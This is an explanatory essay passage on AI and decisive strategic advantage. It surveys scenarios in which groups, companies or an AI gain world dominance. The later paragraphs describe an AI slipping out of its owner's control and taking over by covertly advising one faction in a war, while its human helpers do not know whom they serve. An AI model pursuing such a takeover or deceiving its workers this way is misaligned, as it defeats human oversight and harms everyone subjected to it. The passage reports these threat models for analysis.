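A small group would first have to gain control of its own country. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled an AI able to defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier. But a group that did not yet control its government might have to keep its weapons secret, and Pimpale notes that secret weapons are useful only if someone uses them. A threat cannot make people obey if they do not know about it. The group might therefore be able to kill its opponents long before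 it could safely give them orders.

Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and other physical capital, which then doubles every month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. If the capital doubled only once a year, the company would have just $1.7 trillion by then. The company would also need its government not to intervene as it became the world's strongest industrial power.

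An AI acting for itself might have fewer scruples and less fear of failure. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that stop people from exploiting a decisive advantage would not stop an AI. For example, people dislike betting everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might not. Its copies might also share the same goals, so it would avoid the trouble that conquerors have had with ambitious generals and client rulers.

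The state that built the AI might lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat every other military would be a mortal threat to its owner if it stopped obeying. Anyone who assumes that the leading state would rule the world therefore also assumes that it could control its own AI.

Such an AI would at first need people to run its power stations and make its chips. It could get their help without their knowing whom they were working for. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. The people on that side would cooperate because they thought they were fighting for themselves, as the Tlaxcalans did when they joined Cortés. Once robots could do their work, the AI might no longer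 need political control.
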